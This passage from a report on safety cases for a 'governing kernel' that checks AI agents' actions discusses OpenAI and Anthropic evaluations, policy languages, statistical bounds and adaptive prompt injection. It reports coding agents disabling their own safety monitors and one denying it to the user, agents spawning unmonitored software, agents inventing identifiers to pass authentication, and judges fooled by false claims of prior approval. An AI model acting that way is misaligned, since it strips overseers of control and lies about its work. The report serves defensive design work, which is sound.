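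None of these incidents shows how often a governing kernel would fail, or that one would have worked. No kernel was checking each action against a narrow permission, and no one ran the same agents with and without such a check. The conditions were also unusual, because the evaluators had asked the models to attack computer systems and had removed some of their safeguards. OpenAI found that its production instructions and surrounding software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. But the unusual conditions are useful for testing a kernel's assumptions, because a kernel is supposed to hold even when the model misbehaves.

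### When ordinary instructions weaken the monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases from routine engineering work, in which the agents had not been asked to carry out an attack or pass an impossible test. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes how agents read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken the system that watched for misbehavior. One agent had been told not to post messages in a workplace chat while searching it, and it applied that instruction to automatic safety alerts too. Another removed the monitoring while copying part of a program, then denied it when the user asked.

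In both cases, a parent agent delegated the change to a subagent. The first subagent warned against silencing the alerts, but complied when its parent insisted. In the second case, the parent replaced a firm requirement for monitoring with a vaguer one when it passed on the task, and both agents then treated the monitor as optional. Both failures arose from an arrangement in which one component both plans actions and permits them, so no independent component could refuse.

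According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. For the design of a kernel, the answer matters less than the fact that the agents could change the monitor's settings, because Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof applies even to well-meant changes.

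OpenAI has also seen several cases in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off for that software but not for the agent. *AgentKernel*'s rule that permissions can only shrink along a chain of delegation does not cover this, because the new software may have no extra permissions. *AgentKernel* also needs a rule that whatever an agent starts must be monitored at least as closely as the agent.

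OpenAI has told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. The reviewer is an LLM judge, so its protection of the other monitor depends on it recognizing each attempt. The company also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that does not meet this requirement.

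## The safety case for a governing kernel, step by step

The safety cases that OpenAI plans to require would cover only its monitoring. A governing kernel needs a broader safety case because it is supposed to prevent harm as well as detect it. None of the designs described so far has a complete safety case, but together they supply many of the parts.

Safety cases are much older than language models. Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The car industry, healthcare and others adopted them later.

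In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) set out an early version of a step-by-step safety case for AI. A developer defines the system and its setting, lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies the assumptions about the setting and divides the system into parts. The developer then assesses the risk from each part alone, and then from the parts interacting. To support the case, the developer can argue that the AI is unable to cause the outcomes, that controls prevent them, that the AI is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

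The safety case for a kernel needs the argument from control. This argument assumes that some models and users follow the best strategy they have for causing harm, and tries to show that the controls still stop them. Clymer and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes such as thousands of deaths, but the same structure also works for smaller harms such as a stolen payment.

### The argument as a tree

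Suppose that the phone used for the Lyon errand has one user, a fixed list of apps, and a governing kernel with its own confirmation screen. The safety case covers two harms. Money could go to a payee, or in an amount, that the user has not confirmed. Or a private file could reach an outside address that the user has not approved. The argument would then look like this:

```
CLAIM  On this phone, no system agent or application agent can
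       cause a listed harm without passing a correct check.

   1   The policy expresses each listed harm as a rule.
   2   Every path to a listed harm goes through the kernel.
   3   No agent can alter the kernel, its policy or its records.
   4   The kernel's decisions follow the policy.
   5   Permitted actions cannot combine into a listed harm.
   6   Refusals and failures leave the phone in a safe state.
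```

The evidence for these six sub-claims will differ in strength. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger that separates evidence by strength. An exact claim covers every run of the system under stated assumptions. A risk claim bounds the probability of a violation. A test result covers only the runs in the test, so a count of zero failures can't substitute for an exact claim or a risk claim.

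Risk claims also weaken quickly when an argument depends on several of them. If each of the six sub-claims had a risk of at most 1%, established with 95% confidence, adding them up would give a combined risk of at most 6%, with only 70% confidence. A designer therefore has good reason to make as many of the sub-claims exact as possible.

### Expressing the harms as rules

The evidence for sub-claim 1 would be a study of what could go wrong and, for each harm, a rule that ordinary code can test. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments. Code can check a spending cap, or a rule that nothing goes out after the user revokes access. But for a rule against emailing personal information, someone or something has to judge what counts as personal. The phone's rule about private files is exact only if "private" means that the file carries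 a label.

A simpler policy language makes the rules easier to check. Ray proves that if a language has two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can decide for every policy whether that policy ever forbids anything. A language whose counters can only go up, and can only be compared with fixed limits, avoids this problem and can still express caps and revocation.

Whether a rule is exact also depends on the agent's tools. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, a rule forbids uploading a file that was copied from a list of servers. The rule is exact if the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, but only approximate if the agent types commands into a general-purpose shell.

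A missing rule would defeat this sub-claim. Huang describes a simulated telephone company whose customer-service agent sold a customer extra data for $2 after reading twice that the customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes. The rules required the agent to check usage before selling more data, and it had, so it broke none of them.

Agenra has a similar gap. Its rule that a message must come from `Sanitize` doesn't restrict what goes into `Sanitize`. An agent could run an attacker's text through the tool and send the result to Alice, which would also use up the one message the policy allows. Shivakumar and colleagues show that another rule closes this gap, but someone has to notice the gap before they can add the rule.

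### Closing the paths and protecting the kernel

Sub-claim 2 needs an inventory of the paths to each harm and a barrier that blocks any path outside the kernel. Huang's telephone agent provides an example of what a kernel can achieve once these are in place. In 32 recorded runs, the agent read that a line's contract had ended, so it was not allowed to restore the line. It restored the line anyway in 30 of those runs, and the benchmark scored 22 of the 30 as successes. When Huang replayed the calls through a gate that checks this rule, the gate refused all 30.

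The gate enforces the rule exactly if every call to restore a line goes through it and the record it checks is still the current one when the call runs. If the current record no longer matches the facts, the gate will follow its rule and still allow the harm.

One overlooked path defeats this sub-claim, as the unchecked system calls in *Governed MCP* and the package service in OpenAI's evaluation showed. Hiring people to look for such paths helps, but Clymer and colleagues concede that a team of testers is unlikely to think of every strategy. Limiting the available paths by design gives stronger evidence. If an agent's virtual machine has only one network connection, an inspector can examine that connection without imagining everything the agent might try.

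For sub-claim 3, the best available evidence is a proof like seL4's for the code that separates programs, and hardware that checks the kernel when the phone starts. A proof about the policy checker is not enough. For example, Agenra's checks come with proofs, but the boundary between the agent and the checker relies on Python objects in a shared process, which Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge does not isolate arbitrary Python code.

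The policy needs the same protection as the code. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker could switch off the checks for a whole fleet of agents by changing a shared policy file. Central monitoring might miss the attack, because agents that all change in the same way appear to have received a legitimate update. Everyone with permission to edit the policy is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

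### Decisions that follow the policy

For fixed rules, proofs like those for Tether and Agenra support sub-claim 4. When a rule depends on an LLM judge or on the user, only measurements are available, and the measurements of users are discouraging.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode, the product's LLM judge, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

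Anthropic sells the judge, and the testers may have been less careful than people working on their own code. But actual Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the result is believable and supports Willison's worry about constant requests for approval. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. A phone that asks once, about the payee and the price, will probably get better answers than one that asks at every step.

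### Permitted actions that combine

An agent that can read the medical letter but can't send anything is harmless on its own, and so is an agent that can send email but can't read private files. If they can exchange data, they can leak the letter together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone. The smallest example has three capabilities, one of which requires both of the others. A map that records only links from one single capability to another can't represent this joint requirement, so an inspector using it would miss the danger.

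Testing every combination is rarely possible. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) studies agents' skills, which are packages of abilities. Developers usually vet each skill separately. The paper counts every order in which an agent could use some or all of the abilities without repeating any. A skill with five abilities allows 325 sequences. Vetting two such skills separately covers 650 sequences, but an agent with both has 9,864,100 available if the skills have no abilities in common.

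The better evidence for sub-claim 5 is a proof that covers all sequences at once, such as the proof of Tether's seven properties. For the phone, such a proof might show that data with a private label never reaches an unapproved address, whatever the agents do and in whatever order. An action missing from the model or a label lost when data passes between agents would defeat the proof.

*AgentKernel* gives an example of such a chain in software development. A comment on a proposed code change contains a planted instruction. One agent reviews the change and stores a summary that repeats the instruction. Another agent later reads the summary as trusted background and releases malicious code. Each agent has permission for its own step, so to stop this, a kernel would have to record where the summary came from.

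### Refusing and failing safely

A refusal can leave a task half finished. If the kernel blocks a payment after the rail agent has reserved a seat, the user has a reservation to cancel. If the phone crashes during a payment, it may be unclear whether the money has gone. Engineers could collect evidence for sub-claim 6 by stopping the kernel, the network and the apps at each stage and checking the result. Agenra's limit on attempts prevents a second message after an unclear outcome, but it doesn't undo completed actions.

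Agents also react to refusals. Ray ran the same agent on 389 attack cases, without a gate and with each of two gates that used a language model. The stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. The more lenient gate stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check or found another unsafe route after being blocked. Tests of agents without a kernel therefore can't show how the same agents would behave with one.

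The fallback may also be weaker than the check it replaces. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, although a series of blocked actions might make them more alert. For payments, it would be safer for the kernel to stop the task than to ask the user.

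### How much a test can support

Aura carried out 2 of 45 harmful tasks, or 4.4%. If those tasks were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 0.5% to 15.1%. The better version of Doubao carried out 18 of 45, for an interval of about 26% to 56%. Aura's advantage is therefore unlikely to be luck, but 45 tasks are too few to estimate its true rate precisely. Even a perfect score on the ten tasks with prompt injections would support only an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate for such tasks.

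When a system has no failures in `n` independent trials, the upper bound `p` with 95% confidence comes from

`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05`, so `p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

Zero failures in 300 trials therefore support a bound of about 1%. A safety case may need a much lower one. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit on the chance of a catastrophe during a whole deployment. If agents take 1,000 consequential actions during the deployment, the risk per action must be about one in a million, and supporting that would take roughly three million trials without a failure.

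The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. One of Huang's rules had no violations in 456 runs, but those runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks. With the tasks as the independent units, the bound is 2.6%, rather than the 0.66% it would be if all the runs were independent.

The same correction applies to a test that Anthropic commissioned, in which none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against its recent models in auto mode. The testers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, so the upper bound on the success rate is about 4.1% by scenario instead of 0.4% by attempt. The test also provides little evidence about the judge, because even without it the models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks.

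### When the attacker learns from each refusal

Suppose an LLM judge misses 1% of harmful actions. If an agent makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

`1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%`

An attacker's attempts are not independent either. A model tends to give the same answer to the same text, so resending it is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Revising the text after each refusal can work much better.

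Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured both kinds of attack on agents that read web pages. They first tried each injection unchanged, most of them collected from real websites. If it failed, another model revised it using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total. The middle column below is what the formula gives for 64 independent attempts at the original success rate:

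| Agent's model | Original injection succeeded | Formula for 64 attempts | Succeeded within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 32% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93% | 93.6% |

The formula is unreliable and can err in either direction. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5 in the fixed test but was far easier to mislead after the attacks were revised. These experiments tested agents, not separate judges, but attacks on a judge that reads an attacker's text can be revised in the same way.

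A second model may not provide an independent check. Chen and colleagues found that attacks eventually succeeded against all seven models they tested on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, or 28%. If the models' weaknesses had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 12%. People and models also miss many of the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

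Ray gives a bound that allows for an attacker. Suppose that ordinary testing holds the risk over a task of `H` actions to `δ`, and that an attacker can raise the judge's chance of missing a harmful action by at most `η`. Then

`risk ≤ δ + H · η`

With `δ` at 1% and 100 actions, an increase of one percentage point pushes the bound above 100%, which makes it useless. In Ray's experiment, a short note falsely claiming prior approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

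Checks outside the model have so far held up better than defenses that rely on the model itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defenses with an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces permissions outside the model. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adapted ones 2.6%. The paper warns that it used a single hand-made attack on one weak model, so the attack may have been poor.

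### Why a hard ceiling helps

A permission ceiling limits the loss no matter how often the judge is wrong. If the kernel has issued tokens for `k` payments of at most `L` each, the agents can't spend more than `k × L`. For the Lyon errand, they can make only one payment of at most €60, and only to the railway.

Suppose instead that the judge is the card's only safeguard, and a hostile page keeps getting the agent to propose €600 payments. Even if the judge misses only 1% of them and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. With the token, further attempts can't increase the maximum loss. That limit doesn't depend on independent attempts or a representative test, so even an adaptive attacker would have to get past the kernel to exceed it.

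The ceiling has to limit the right quantity. One of Ray's example policies caps the amount each recipient can receive per day. An agent could stay within it by paying many recipients, so the user would also need a cap on the total. Some harms take only one action. A single email can reveal a whole medical letter, so limiting the number of emails would help very little, and the kernel has to restrict who can receive them.

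### Objections to safety cases

A well-organized argument can make a weak system look safe. Feakins and colleagues report two versions of this objection to safety cases from AI researchers. Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs to present only one compelling case, after which testing can stop.

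Feakins and colleagues answer that the second objection misreads British military practice, in which safety work continues until a system leaves service. They also think the main purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence throughout development. But they agree that a bad one can become "paper safety", an exercise that approves a decision already made. They think AI safety cases risk this because most argue from tests shortly before release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. A kernel fits this view fairly well, since the strongest evidence of its safety comes from how it is built.

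Confirmation bias is harder to guard against, because the team that writes the case usually wants to release the system. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British defence ministry have already examined and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases.

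Whatever the format, someone should be assigned to try to disprove each sub-claim, using tests the developer hasn't seen. Anthropic did something like this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which shared one set of attacks and held back another. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the first set, the judge caught about half of the attacks in the second set that it had previously missed, and its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is good evidence of improvement, but an attacker could still exploit a 7% miss rate.

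*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses false confidence by applying a method called Assurance 2.0, which assesses the logic of the argument, the probability of its lowest-level claims and the remaining risks separately. This would stop a developer from using a flawless proof of sub-claim 4 to hide weak evidence for sub-claim 2. The method can't assign a probability to a path nobody has thought of.

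A safety case can also go out of date. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional cases assume the system is fairly stable and people manage changes to it. For agents, it recommends recording who has delegated which authority, which assumptions have changed, what remains unknown and which events would invalidate the case. On the phone, such events might include a new app, a different model or a wider permission ceiling. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with OpenAI's reviewer may already have been out of date when it was published, because OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer about a week earlier.

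### One kernel or many checks

The six sub-claims assume a central kernel, but designers could also put a check in each application or between each pair of agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) supports checks between agents with experiments in a simulated society of agents. It concludes that each party should verify an interaction for itself, and that a trusted intermediary could not replace these checks. The result covers only rules that the format of an interaction can express. On a phone, the user would also have to trust checks by companies whose interests differ from the user's.

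A central kernel is a single point of failure. If it stops, every agent stops, and a bad policy affects all of them. Separate checks limit the damage from one mistake but create more opportunities to make one. *MAS-Guard* (2026) argues for a unified guardrail because it is hard to apply a consistent policy across a collection of different ones. Separate checks would also have to share labels to track private data between agents.

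Both arrangements lack some context. Aura's kernel has no access to the hateful post that a comment would endorse, while an application has access to the post but may have no information about the rest of the task. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) found that agents often carried out harmful tasks when a central planner gave them only small fragments, because no fragment revealed the purpose. In other tests, though, a worker refused to write malicious code after the planner had approved the request, so local judgment is worth having even if it is unreliable.

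Delay depends mainly on whether a check uses a language model. Fixed rules take milliseconds or less, while a language model judge takes longer, and an attacker may be able to make it take much longer. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes a test in which one check took over 12 minutes and made the whole group of agents unusable. If every message has to pass one central judge, a single slow check can delay all the agents.

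The biggest drawback of the checks may be that they prevent useful work. Ray's stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 in 949 runs to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model they tried as a detector, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. A small model trained for the job wrongly flagged 1% to 7% and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models.

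Fixed rules also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. How much useful work the rules prevent varies with the policy and the model. *ConfGuard* (2026) cites a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, about twice what Hempel and colleagues measured with CaMeL's policies switched on.

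### A small kernel with judgment in the applications

A hybrid design gives each kind of check the work it does best. The kernel enforces only limits that ordinary code can test, such as the payee, the amount, the number of uses and the labels on data. It contains no language model, so it can be small enough to verify. The applications and their judges decide questions of meaning within those limits:

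| | Central kernel that also judges meaning | Checks only in the applications | Small kernel plus application checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point of failure | Yes, with a large trusted base | No, but one weak application may expose the others | Yes, with a much smaller trusted base |
| Context | The whole task, but little content | The content, but little of the task | Both, though in separate places |
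| Delay | A judge may hold up every agent | Varies by application | Short for fixed rules, longer where an application uses a judge |
| Main cost | Securing and running the central judge | Keeping many policies consistent | Setting good limits and maintaining both kinds of check |

For the Lyon errand, the kernel would enforce the limits on the payment. The rail app could decide whether a €3 seat reservation belongs to "the cheapest train", and the bank could stop a payment that looked unusual for this customer. In an industrial setting, *ConfGuard* checks the values a maintenance agent proposes against a physical model of the machine. Such a check would reject an impossible reading from a trusted source, which a kernel that tracked only where values came from could accept.

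The applications must be able to refuse or narrow an action but never to widen it, as in Agenra. A misled judge can then at worst approve everything the kernel already allows. The designer can therefore test a ceiling by asking whether the loss would be tolerable if every judge always approved. It probably would be for one €60 payment to the railway, but it would not be for general access to a bank account.

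Some products use similar names for weaker protections. Anthropic describes "hard denies" in auto mode, such as a ban on sending secrets outside. The judge applies this ban, so it works only when the judge detects that an action would break it. It is therefore a stricter instruction to the judge rather than a ceiling in the sense used here.

*Position* (2026) goes further and argues that no single layer of enforcement can make agents safe, however well built. This seems right for a user's intentions, which the kernel can't check, but it is too strong for a narrow harm such as an unconfirmed payment, which a sound kernel could be enough to prevent. With the hybrid design, the phone's safety case could state exactly whom agents can pay and the most they can spend, provided its assumptions about the hardware and configuration hold. Its claim that the user gets the right train would still rest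 on tests of the judges.

The hybrid also makes the choice of ceilings more important. A ceiling that is too high gives little protection, and one that is too low leads users to look for ways around it. Whoever sets the ceilings can use them to keep out competitors, as the dispute over the Doubao phone showed. The safety case should therefore state who sets them and how others can challenge them.
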